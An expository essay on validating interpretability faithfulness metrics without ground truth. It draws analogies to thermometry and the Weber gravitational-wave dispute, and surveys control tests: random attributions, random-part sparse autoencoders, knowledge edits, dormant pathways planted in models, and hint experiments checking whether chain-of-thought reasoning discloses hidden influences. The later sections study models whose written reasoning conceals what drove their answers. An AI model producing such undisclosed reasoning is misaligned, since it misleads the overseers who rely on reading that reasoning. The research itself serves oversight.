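# Validating interpretability metrics when the true explanation is unknown

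## Faithfulness metrics and why checking one leads to a regress

Interpretability research tries to work out how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A network's behavior depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts. Reading the weights doesn't show why the network called one film review positive and the next one negative. Interpretability methods try to supply explanations, meaning claims about which inputs, internal components or features produce a model's output.

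An attribution explains an output by giving each input feature, such as a word or a pixel, a number for its contribution. These numbers can be laid over the text or image as a heat map. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims performs a given task. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained to rewrite a model's activations (the intermediate numbers between input and output) as a few active features at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will match one recognizable concept. Tests of all three rely heavily on ablation, in which the researcher replaces an internal signal or a piece of the input with zero, an average, or its value on another input (resampling), and records how the output changes.

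In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked language model researchers to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which much of the literature had conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computes. For example, if a model has an extra component that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones, its explanations will probably be very plausible but are not guaranteed to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of how the model reached it.

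The two properties also diverge in data. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven language datasets in which people had marked the words that support the right answer, then scored several attribution methods on them. One of these methods, LIME, fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered copies of an input. On a dataset of commonsense multiple-choice questions, LIME matched the human marks slightly worse than random numbers did (0.544 against 0.594, where 1 is perfect). Yet deleting the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence in its answer about three times as much as deleting random words. That result counts in LIME's favor, and against the human marks as a guide, only if the drop in confidence is a good sign of faithfulness.

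### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A faithfulness metric is a procedure that gives an explanation a score meant to track its faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two that remain in wide use. Write f(x) for the probability that the model gives its original prediction on the input x, and S for the set of features that the explanation picks out. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without S)

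sufficiency = f(x) − f(S alone)

To measure comprehensiveness, the researcher deletes the features in S. If those features drove the prediction, the model's confidence should fall, so a higher score is better. To measure sufficiency, the researcher deletes everything except S. If S was enough to produce the prediction, confidence should stay about the same, so a lower score is better. Either score is negative when the deletion makes the model more confident. Because an attribution ranks features instead of selecting a set, DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words in turn as S and average the results. They offered the two metrics as a starting point and said that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question.

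Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give the same explanation opposite ratings, even for a function with two inputs. Let f = x1 OR x2, which returns 1 if at least one input is 1, and let a removed input count as 0. For the input (1,1), f returns 1. Consider the explanation {x1}, which attributes this output to the first input. If we remove x1, f still returns 1 because x2 is 1, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 1 = 0, the worst score. If we keep x1 and remove x2, f again returns 1, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best score. For x1 AND x2, which returns 1 only if both inputs are 1, the same explanation scores 1 on both metrics, which is the best score for comprehensiveness and the worst for sufficiency.

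| Explanation at (1,1) | OR: comprehensiveness | OR: sufficiency | AND: comprehensiveness | AND: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x1} | 0 (worst) | 0 (best) | 1 (best) | 1 (worst) |
| {x1, x2} | 1 (best) | 0 (best) | 1 (best) | 0 (best) |

Which score to believe for OR depends on what the explanation {x1} means. If it means that x1 was enough to produce the output, it is true, as its sufficiency score indicates. Comprehensiveness is the right metric if it means that the output would have been different without x1, which is false. Choosing {x1, x2} instead doesn't settle the matter, because although it gets the best score on both metrics, it gets the same two scores for AND, which is a different function. A complete explanation of OR at this input would include the fact that either value alone would have been enough, and no set of inputs can express that.

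Jacovi and Goldberg trace this kind of test to an assumption they do not endorse, that the parts of an input contribute to the output independently. OR violates this assumption. The result also depends on what replaces the removed inputs. If the researcher fills each one with a coin flip instead of a 0, the comprehensiveness of {x1, x2} for OR drops from 1 to an average of 0.25, since OR returns 1 on three of the four combinations. Real text adds another problem, which Zhao and Aletras (2023) emphasize in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. A sentence with words removed may resemble nothing in the model's training data, and the model may well process it in a different way from the one the explanation is supposed to describe.

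The whole OR function fits on one line, so a reader can see everything it does, decide what an explanation of it should claim, and choose a metric to match. Nobody can do this for language models, which is why people want explanations of them.

### The regress

Meta-evaluation is the testing of a metric, as opposed to the testing of an explanation. The obvious way to do it is to take some explanations known to be true and some known to be false, score them all, and see whether the true ones come out ahead. This calls for ground truth, meaning explanations that are known to be correct independently of the metric under test. On an ordinary trained model the plan runs into trouble:

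1. To trust an explanation of the model, one needs a metric whose scores track faithfulness.
2. To trust the metric, one needs explanations of the model already known to be true.
3. On a real model, those come only from another interpretability method.
4. What that method produces is again an explanation, so step 1 applies to it.

The argument depends mainly on step 3. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply the true explanations, because someone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. Words marked by annotators do not help either, since they record what the model should have used. If a model gets an answer wrong for a silly reason, a faithful explanation will mention that reason, and a comparison with human marks will penalize the explanation. Models designed to be readable are not a reliable source of true explanations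 either. Attention, a mechanism with weights that indicate how strongly a model draws on each word, was treated as a built-in explanation until several groups cast doubt on that reading. Zhao and Aletras name the lack of ground truth as a main obstacle to comparing faithfulness metrics.

Newer metrics can introduce another explanation that needs checking. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, test whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful to how it gets its answers. They run the model with and without the reasoning, use an SAE to find the features that are active both times, remove those features, and record how far the probability of the answer falls. They count a large fall as evidence of faithfulness. But the claim that the SAE's features are the concepts the model works with is itself an explanation of the model, so it needs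 checking too. Wang and colleagues did test their metric by varying the SAE and by removing random features for comparison, which hardly changed the probability. These are sensible precautions, but they do not compare the metric's scores with a known truth.

The argument is slightly too strong in two places. First, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation simple enough to be useful will be strictly faithful, because simplifying a model loses information about it, and they prefer to grade faithfulness by degree. A metric could then be tested on pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful than the other, and such pairs may be easier to find than perfectly true explanations. Second, a person can know one fact about a model without understanding the rest of it, for instance because they built that fact into the model. Both points make some tests possible, but neither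 removes the difficulty for an arbitrary explanation of an arbitrary model.

There are three kinds of reply to the regress. One is to stop it at something trusted, either a network with a mechanism that researchers built into it, so that the true explanation is known in advance, or an axiom, a formal requirement that any acceptable metric has to meet. With a built network, the question is whether results found on a built or altered model also hold for ordinary trained models. An axiom avoids this problem, but someone has to explain why it captures faithfulness and a rival axiom does not. The OR example suggests how that argument can go.

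Another reply is to accept mutual support. If several metrics with different weaknesses give the same ranking of explanations, one can treat the agreement as evidence for all of them, although no single one has firm footing. The obvious danger is a shared error. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both delete things, and if deletion is misleading on some model, it can mislead both. (On real models the two often do not agree in the first place.)

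The remaining reply is to judge explanations by an outcome that anyone can measure directly, instead of comparing them with the truth. For example, one can test whether people predict the model's mistakes better with the explanation than without it. In Jacovi and Goldberg's counterexample, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and do better at their task, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model works. Success on a task therefore shows that an explanation is useful for that task, but showing that it is faithful takes further argument.

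### Thermometers that disagreed

Physicists once faced the same kind of circularity in measuring temperature, and more or less escaped it. Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how. Early thermometer makers marked the level of the liquid in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divided the space between into equal steps. Thermometers with different liquids agreed only at those two points, so at most one of them could be right. Where mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water 26, according to Chang's figures, as given in the NYU lecture notes *Inventing Temperature*.

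Chang calls the difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). We want to measure a quantity X, here temperature, but can't observe it directly, so we infer it from a quantity Y that we can observe, the height of a column of liquid. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y. We can't establish that law by experiment, because that would take independent values of X, which we need the thermometer to get. The same regress arises when X is faithfulness and Y is a drop in the model's confidence.

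The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to end the regress by checking thermometers against a calculation he trusted. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and calculated the temperature of the mixture. On a scale where water boils at 80, an equal mixture of freezing and boiling water should be at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury and declared that nature had surely given it to us for making thermometers. His calculation assumes, however, that warming water by a degree takes the same amount of heat whether the water is cold or hot, which was false under some theories of heat. John Dalton argued that the mixtures must be warmer than De Luc had calculated, while on René-Just Haüy's theory they had to be cooler. De Luc had constructed a case with a known answer, but that answer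 depended on a theory that no one could yet test.

Another way to stop the regress is by definition. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, surveys such attempts. Ernst Mach thought there was no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people chose one as the standard. The physicist Percy Bridgman went further and identified each quantity with the operation that measures it, so that length by ruler and length by light pulse are strictly speaking two quantities. An interpretability researcher can likewise define faithfulness as comprehensiveness. This ends the regress but also removes the reason for caring about the score, because the metric is now right by definition whatever the model is doing, and sufficiency measures something other than faithfulness. Tal lists this automatic reliability among the problems that made most philosophers give up Bridgman's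 view.

The French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault set a weaker requirement, that all thermometers of a good type should at least give the same reading in the same situation. Chang calls this test comparability, and it requires hardly any theory of heat. Mercury thermometers failed it. In results from 1847, when the air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer in crystal glass read 360.5°C and one in ordinary glass read 354.0°C. Regnault then compared air thermometers filled with air at different densities, and up to about 340°C they never differed by more than 0.3 degrees. From then on he used air thermometers for all temperatures above 100°C.

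Chang acknowledges the test's limits. At around 320°C, a thermometer filled with another gas differed by nearly 3 degrees from the air thermometer. Regnault showed only that air thermometers are consistent, not that air expands uniformly with temperature. Several types of thermometer might have passed the test and still contradicted one another, or none might have passed. The procedure also presupposes what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation. Granados Mateo observes in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that there was never a final proof, since one could always think of another condition to vary. At some point people had to judge that the agreement was good enough to build on.

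The evidence was even weaker above the range of ordinary thermometers. Josiah Wedgwood had measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. Critics rejected his scale, but their alternatives were no better established. "Their main strength was in their agreement with each other," Chang writes in a passage reproduced in the NYU notes.

Chang explains thermometry's progress as epistemic iteration, in which people use a standard they have reason to doubt to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. Bodily sensations of hot and cold were good enough to show that early thermometers tracked something real, and people then used the thermometers to find where sensation goes wrong. Regnault's air thermometer contained a stretch of thin tubing whose temperature he took with a mercury thermometer, the type that had failed the test. This was acceptable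 because the tubing held little air and mercury was reliable enough at low temperatures. Claude Pouillet also used imperfect instruments, and put the freezing point of mercury near −40°C because an air thermometer, a thermocouple and some alcohol thermometers converged on that value.

This is a version of coherentism, the view that beliefs can justify one another without resting on any that justify themselves. The opposing view, foundationalism, holds that justification has to end in self-justifying beliefs. Coherentists such as Chang accept that measurement is circular but deny that the circularity is vicious, because the standards and the concept of the quantity improve together over time. Even if truth is the ultimate aim, Chang says in a passage quoted in NYU's notes on the later chapters of *Inventing Temperature*, "it cannot serve as a usable criterion of judgement." Progress has to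 be judged by criteria such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity. The same notes compare Chang's process to Newton's method, which solves equations by repeatedly correcting a guess and can fail altogether if the initial guess is bad.

### Gravitational waves and the calibration dispute

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. Weber's detector was a large aluminum bar, isolated from ordinary vibration, with crystals that turned any remaining tremor into an electrical signal. It registered about seven events a day. According to *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin, 2010), this was roughly a thousand times the rate that theory allowed. Six other experiments looked for the waves and found nothing.

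Harry Collins, a sociologist who had been following the field since 1972, saw in the dispute a general problem that he named the experimenters' regress. Finding out whether waves of that strength reach the Earth requires a good detector, and a good detector is one that gives the right result, but the right result depends on whether the waves are there. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins 2016) explains that repeating the experiment could not settle the matter by itself, because nobody could tell whether the people repeating it had done so adequately. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's seminar handout on Collins's chapter, lists some surprising reasons that the physicists Collins interviewed gave for believing one group over another, including the size of the laboratory, the style of presentation and the experimenter's nationality. Feiten also points out that this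 doesn't show scientific criteria were lacking, since scientists may use non-scientific criteria even where scientific ones exist.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that a scientific criterion did exist, namely calibration. One tests an instrument on a signal whose properties are already known. The entry by Franklin that is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* gives an everyday case: before trusting a new spectrometer on an unknown substance, check that it reproduces the familiar lines of hydrogen. Weber's critics did something similar. They injected pulses of known energy into their bars as surrogate signals, stand-ins for gravitational waves, and their detectors picked them up. With Weber's method of analysis neither Weber nor the critics could find the pulses. The critics had also swapped data and programs among themselves, and had tried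 Weber's method on their own data without seeing any waves. Weber, meanwhile, had to admit to a programming error that produced spurious coincidences between two detectors. By 1975 almost everyone had concluded that the claim was unfounded. (The LIGO observatories made the first accepted detection in September 2015, with far more sensitive instruments.)

Collins did not accept that calibration breaks the regress, because calibration assumes that the surrogate signal affects the instrument in nearly the same way as the real one. Usually this assumption is too obvious to mention, but here one physicist objected that a pulse at one end of a bar is unlike a wave that acts on the whole bar at once, and tried to calibrate with a small rotating bar instead. Collins thought Weber could have held out for longer by refusing to accept the pulses as a fair test. Weber did argue that real gravitational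 waves must last longer than the critics supposed, which would have explained how a method could miss the critics' short pulses and still detect real waves.

Franklin's argument about Weber seems stronger than Collins's. The suggestion about longer waves was testable, and Ronald Drever looked for long pulses and found none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, the adequacy of the surrogate is clear in most experiments, and where it is not, physicists put considerable effort into establishing it. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, finds calibration and measurement closely entangled at the collider but denies that the regress follows. Still, Collins is right that calibration assumes the surrogate is sufficiently like the real signal, and the same assumption applies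 in interpretability. Planting a mechanism in a network and checking whether a metric gives the true explanation a good score is like injecting a pulse into a detector. How much the result tells us about an ordinary model depends on how closely the planted mechanism resembles those that ordinary training produces.

Sometimes no surrogate is needed. Collins had earlier studied attempts to copy a type of laser. The attempts were difficult and often failed, but nobody argued about whether a given laser worked, because a working one could vaporize concrete. Judging by outcome is most convincing when the outcome is what the device is for, as it is with a laser. But an explanation that helps someone with a task may be useful and still unfaithful, as with the highlighted commas.

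### Where the analogy is weak

Regnault's test assumed that a body has one temperature, so when two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong. Faithfulness may not be a single quantity. In the OR example, comprehensiveness and sufficiency gave {x1} opposite ratings even though both worked correctly, because they measure different things. Disagreement between metrics is therefore weaker evidence of error than disagreement between thermometers, and some of it may remain however good the metrics become.

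Thermometry also had a better starting point, because people can feel roughly what is hotter than what, reliably enough to begin the process Chang describes. The corresponding sense for explanations is of plausibility, or how convincing an explanation looks. If plausibility can differ from faithfulness as much as Jacovi and Goldberg say, repeated correction from that starting point might settle on metrics that favor convincing explanations. Psychology may be a closer parallel. *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* (2024) argues that circular measurement is most threatening where theoretical understanding of the quantity is weak, and that many psychological attributes lack the shared, public observations that physicists could rely on. Tal doubts that the slow stabilization that worked for temperature will work for questionnaires about well-being. No theory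 of neural networks yet supports interpretability metrics the way thermodynamics came to support thermometers.

A metric that tracks faithfulness on one network may also fail on another, because networks trained on different tasks may compute in quite different ways. An air thermometer doesn't have this problem, since air behaves the same way from one laboratory to the next. Jacovi and Goldberg allow for such variation when they suggest that the same explanation method might be faithful enough for sentiment in film reviews but not for question answering.

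In other respects, interpretability researchers are much better off than Weber was. He could not switch gravitational waves on and off or observe them by other means. A researcher with a network's weights can read every activation, run the same input a thousand times with one signal changed, and get exact results each time. They can also build a network that contains a mechanism of known design, which nobody in the 1970s could do for a source of gravitational waves. But interpretability researchers have no agreed way to tell which short description of these measurements counts as the true one.

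## Control tests on a real model: random explanations and deliberate edits

The easiest check on a faithfulness metric doesn't require a true explanation. It takes pairs of explanations of the same output, one of them known to be worse, and counts how often the metric ranks them correctly. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees. It also tests the metric much as people use it in practice, to choose between explanations.

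### Random attributions

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, began with a contradiction between two metrics. They took the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" and ranked four attributions of a model's verdict on it. Sufficiency put LIME last and word omission first. (Word omission scores each word by how far the model's confidence falls without it.) A metric based on how many top-ranked words one must delete to change the verdict put LIME first and word omission last. To decide which metrics deserve trust, Chan and colleagues defined the diagnosticity of a metric F as

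D(F) = P(F ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

where u and v are explanations of the same output. A metric that is always right scores 1. One that guesses scores 0.5, provided it never gives both explanations the same score.

Estimating D(F) requires pairs in which u really is more faithful than v, which brings back the regress that Chan and colleagues call a paradox. They instead use pairs in which u is more faithful with a probability above 1 − ε, and prove that the estimate is then off by less than ε. For v, they give every word a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the model. For u, they draw from standard attribution methods, including LIME, word omission and two methods that measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's representation. They presume that ε is small because these methods use the model, but they don't measure ε, which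 would require a metric they already trusted.

Chan and colleagues generated 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two models. Comprehensiveness ranked about 76 percent of the pairs correctly and sufficiency about 74 percent, and they recommend both. The worst metric, which records only whether deleting the top word changes the model's decision, ranked 8 percent correctly on one model and 10 percent on the other. Deleting one word rarely changes the decision, so most pairs tie at zero, and a tie counts as a failure. The metric's scores are therefore not evidence that it favors random explanations, even though they are far below chance.

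A score of 76 percent is weaker evidence than it seems, because word omission and comprehensiveness partly agree by design. Both measure the fall in confidence after a deletion, so they would agree even on a model for which deletion is misleading.

A metric can also pass without measuring faithfulness. For example, a metric could reward an attribution for concentrating on a few words, without ever running the model. It would give the highest possible score to an attribution with all its weight on "the". Random numbers spread the weight fairly evenly, so in a twenty-word sentence the top word gets about a tenth of the total. Attribution methods usually produce more lopsided scores, so this metric would probably score them above random ones and do well on the test.

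People need a metric to choose between two explanations that both look sensible, which is much harder than telling an explanation from random numbers. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have nearly the same diagnosticity, yet they gave {x1} opposite ratings in the OR example. Diagnosticity also can't settle the original dispute over the cop story, because LIME and word omission are always on the "more faithful" side of a pair and so are never compared with each other.

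### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can run the same control on features. An SAE's encoder determines which features are active and how strongly, and its decoder holds one direction for each feature. The sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, approximates the model's activation. If training finds the model's real features, an SAE with randomly chosen directions should do much worse than a trained one.

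Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three such baselines. One has a decoder frozen at random values and another has an encoder frozen at random values, while the rest of the SAE trains as usual. In the third, the decoder directions can move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points (1 would mean no movement). Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, with 73,728 features per SAE. The scores were close on all four standard benchmarks:

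| Benchmark | Fully trained SAE | Baseline with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match between single features and known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise edits to the model's behavior | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. However, the benchmarks may fail to detect a real difference, or the trained SAEs may be hardly better than the baselines, in which case a near-tie is the correct result. The experiment on Gemma can't separate these possibilities, which are easier to test on synthetic activations, where the true features are known. Either way, an interpretability score of 0.90 is not evidence that an SAE has found the model's features, because an SAE with random parts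 gets 0.87.

The baseline with movable directions is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, and training can change which way that component points. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random starting point is almost perpendicular to any particular feature. Training could therefore raise the direction's cosine with a real feature from near zero to about 0.6. The fully frozen baselines are stricter, although half of the SAE is still trained. Korznikov and colleagues found that these too remained competitive.

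### Editing what the model knows

Random numbers can serve as a bad attribution, but random text can't serve as the control for explanations in words because it isn't an explanation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) change the model instead. Suppose a language model is asked, "Is Paris the capital of France?" They make one version of the model in which Berlin is the capital of France and another in which London is. Both versions should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. They define a metric's causal diagnosticity as the share of pairs in which it gives the matching explanation the higher score. Both explanations are fluent and give the right answer, so it is much harder for a metric to pass this control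 by rewarding neatness.

They built four tasks on this plan:

- FactCheck uses questions like the one about Paris.
- Analogy asks the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...". In one version of the model the capitals are intact. In the other the researchers have changed some of them, so that it can get to France only by way of Paris being a city there.
- Object Counting asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it remains two if an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture.
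- Multi-hop Reasoning has 200 questions that take several facts to answer, one of which the researchers changed.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics. Five of them apply to a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Early answering cuts the reasoning short, filler tokens replaces it with dots, and adding mistakes inserts an error. In all three, a large change in the prediction counts as a sign of faithfulness. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, and there a large change counts as a sign of unfaithfulness. CC-SHAP compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. In each cell below, the first score is for Qwen2.5-7B and the second is for Gemma-2-9B, two open models of similar size.

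| Metric | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
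| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Most of these scores are near or below 0.5. Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric, but it never scored above 0.61, and it was significantly better than 0.5 in only five of the eight cases. No metric scored significantly better than 0.5 on Multi-hop. The differences between models are just as worrying. On FactCheck, the filler tokens metric identified the faithful explanation 82 percent of the time for Qwen but 28 percent for Gemma, so someone who validated it on Qwen and then used it on Gemma would have been badly misled.

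The two remaining metrics, simulatability and counterfactual edits, apply to explanations written after the answer. Both scored between 0 and 0.08. Ties are probably the cause here too, because both metrics give yes-or-no verdicts and a tie counts as a failure. Turning filler tokens into a yes-or-no metric lowered its score on FactCheck for Qwen from 0.824 to 0.008.

These results assume that the edits worked. In the main experiments Zaman and Srivastava used in-context editing, which supplies the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so a model might still answer from what it learned in training. To check, they measured perplexity, which is higher for text to which the model assigns lower probability. If an edit worked, the explanation that matches it should have the lower perplexity. This was nearly always the case on FactCheck but less than half the time on Analogy,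 probably because the Analogy edits contradicted very well-known facts. CC-SHAP's very high scores of 0.939 and (for explanations written after the answer) 0.898 are both on Analogy, where there is little reason to believe that the explanation labeled faithful was the faithful one. Perplexity is only an indirect measure of whether the model used the new fact, so even the FactCheck result leaves some doubt that the edits worked.

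The paper also repeats three of the tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, a weight-editing method, and reports strong agreement, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of scores on FactCheck. But that figure depends on two metrics that score near zero under both methods. Among the other six scores, the correlation is about −0.4, and the score for filler tokens drops from 0.824 to 0.459. A metric's causal diagnosticity evidently depends a good deal on how the model is edited.

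### Planting a pathway

Many claims about circuits rest on interventions. A researcher runs a model on "The king from Paris said that", overwrites one internal signal with its value from a run on "The queen from Paris said that", and checks whether the next word changes from "he" to "she". If it does, the researcher concludes that the model uses this signal to track gender. But the altered signal may put the network in a state that no ordinary input produces and activate a pathway that the model never otherwise uses. The next word could then change as expected even if the model doesn't normally use the signal to track gender.

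Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made this problem measurable by planting such pathways in four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes max(0, s − b), where s is a weighted sum of the signals reaching a later layer and b is a threshold. They set b above the largest value of s on any test prompt, so the unit outputs exactly zero on all of them and the model's answers don't change. Finetuning a model to hide a behavior, by contrast, also alters its ordinary computation. An intervention can still push s past the threshold. For about 1.4 million interventions, Liu and Chen switched the planted units off and checked whether the answer changed back, to find out whether the intervention had succeeded by the wrong route.

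Interventions chosen by optimization were the most prone to the problem. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction in the activations that changes the answer when its value is swapped between runs. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways worked by driving individual neurons outside their usual range, they supplied most of the decision in 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes, depending on the model and the type of pathway. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7 percent in GPT-2 and as high as 76 percent in Qwen. Liu and Chen also barred DAS from the part of the activations that carries most of the real signal. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, it still succeeded 12 to 26 percent of the time, always through the planted units. A high success rate for DAS is therefore poor evidence about a model's own mechanism if an easier route exists. For ordinary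 DAS on the pronoun task in GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers cut the share of successes that relied mostly on planted pathways from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent.

Since every intervention now has a label, Liu and Chen could also test methods for detecting those that succeed by the wrong route. A common method measures how far the altered signal lies from naturally occurring ones. They scored each method by the probability that it gives a wrong-route success a higher warning than a right-route one. This score is closely related to diagnosticity, and guessing again gives 0.5. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures did worse than guessing, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46. Wrong-route successes tended to look more natural than right-route ones, perhaps because a small change is enough to activate a planted pathway.

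Their own method forces every neuron in the later layers to stay within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range. This is close to what the method was built to detect, and they describe the test as a sanity check. For a harder test, they spread a pathway over 128 neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so that only the combination was unusual. The score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version of the method recovered some of the loss, but no version worked reliably for pronouns in Qwen.

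### Outside judges of written reasoning

Researchers can also edit the prompt. If adding a misleading hint changes a model's answer, the hint was a cause of the new answer, and a faithful chain of thought ought to mention it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, used this to test several metrics, among them one they call KL-Nec:

KL-Nec = KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

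P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought, and A is the answer. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. KL-Nec measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers shift when its access to its reasoning is blocked. A large shift is supposed to show that the model needed the reasoning.

They compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on difficult multiple-choice questions, keeping only cases where the hint had changed the answer. By their criterion, Qwen's reasoning was faithful in 89.4 percent of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3 percent. Metrics based on entropy and on gradients also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but KL-Nec ranked DeepSeek as more faithful, by a statistically significant margin.

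Jia and colleagues had only limited knowledge of which model was more faithful. They knew that the hint influenced the answer, because they added it themselves and saw the answer change. But they relied on four language models to judge whether each chain of thought acknowledged that influence. Those judgments show whether the reasoning discloses the hint, whereas KL-Nec is meant to show whether the model needs the reasoning, and Jia and colleagues themselves say that these properties are logically independent. A model might state in its reasoning that it is following the hint, yet give the same answer with that reasoning blocked. A low KL-Nec would then be correct. The result shows that KL-Nec is no guide to disclosure, but it doesn't show that KL-Nec fails to measure necessity. Passing the test is also weak evidence for the metrics that did so, because there were only two models to rank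 and a random ranking would be right half the time.

People can also judge faithfulness. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labeled more than 1,000 chains of thought from four language models as faithful or unfaithful. They first worked separately, then discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Their final agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the subject (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Discussing and discarding cases pushes that figure up, and two people can agree about a text while both are wrong about the model.

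An annotator can see that a step is missing, that two steps contradict each other, or that the answer doesn't follow from what came before. Skipped steps were the most common sign of unfaithfulness in the dataset, at 24 percent. But an annotator can't see whether the text had any part in producing the answer. In the hint experiment, a chain of thought that solves the problem smoothly and never mentions the hint would look fine to someone who hadn't seen the model answer differently without the hint. An annotator could also mark reasoning with a gap as unfaithful when the model really did jump to its conclusion. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the internal reasoning is unobservable and that their labels rest on visible signals. They leave to future work the question of whether those signals match what the model does.

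The benchmark's own figures give some reason for caution about its labels. The experts labeled 52 percent of the chains leading to wrong answers unfaithful, against 23 percent of those leading to right ones. Models may be less faithful when they are wrong, or flaws may be easier to notice when the reader knows the answer is wrong. The benchmark also rates language models acting as judges well above methods that alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. A judge reads the same text as the annotators and can use the same signs, so this ranking may partly measure plausibility. I would trust such labels to identify visibly broken reasoning, but not to decide between metrics that test what the model does.

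### Calibrating on the model under study

Some faults can be found without an outside reference by checking the instrument on the model it is meant to measure. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six measurements that went wrong during research on how language models refuse harmful requests. Each returned a believable number instead of an error.

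One of them concerned whether OLMo-3, an open model, draws on moral concepts when it refuses. The instrument takes the direction in the activations that separates refusing from complying, and computes how much of it lies within a three-dimensional space spanned by directions for moral content. A low value at the position just before the model's reply would have suggested that refusal has little to do with morality. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson ran the instrument on moral directions held out from the space, which ought to score high. They scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 cutoff for the top 5 percent of random directions. Because the instrument didn't distinguish moral directions from random ones, a low value for refusal couldn't show that refusal isn't moral.

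This happened because activations at this position vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, compared with 40 or more over the text of the request. In a space that small, a random direction typically has an overlap of about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, with any three-dimensional subspace. The moral directions' overlap was also about 0.45.

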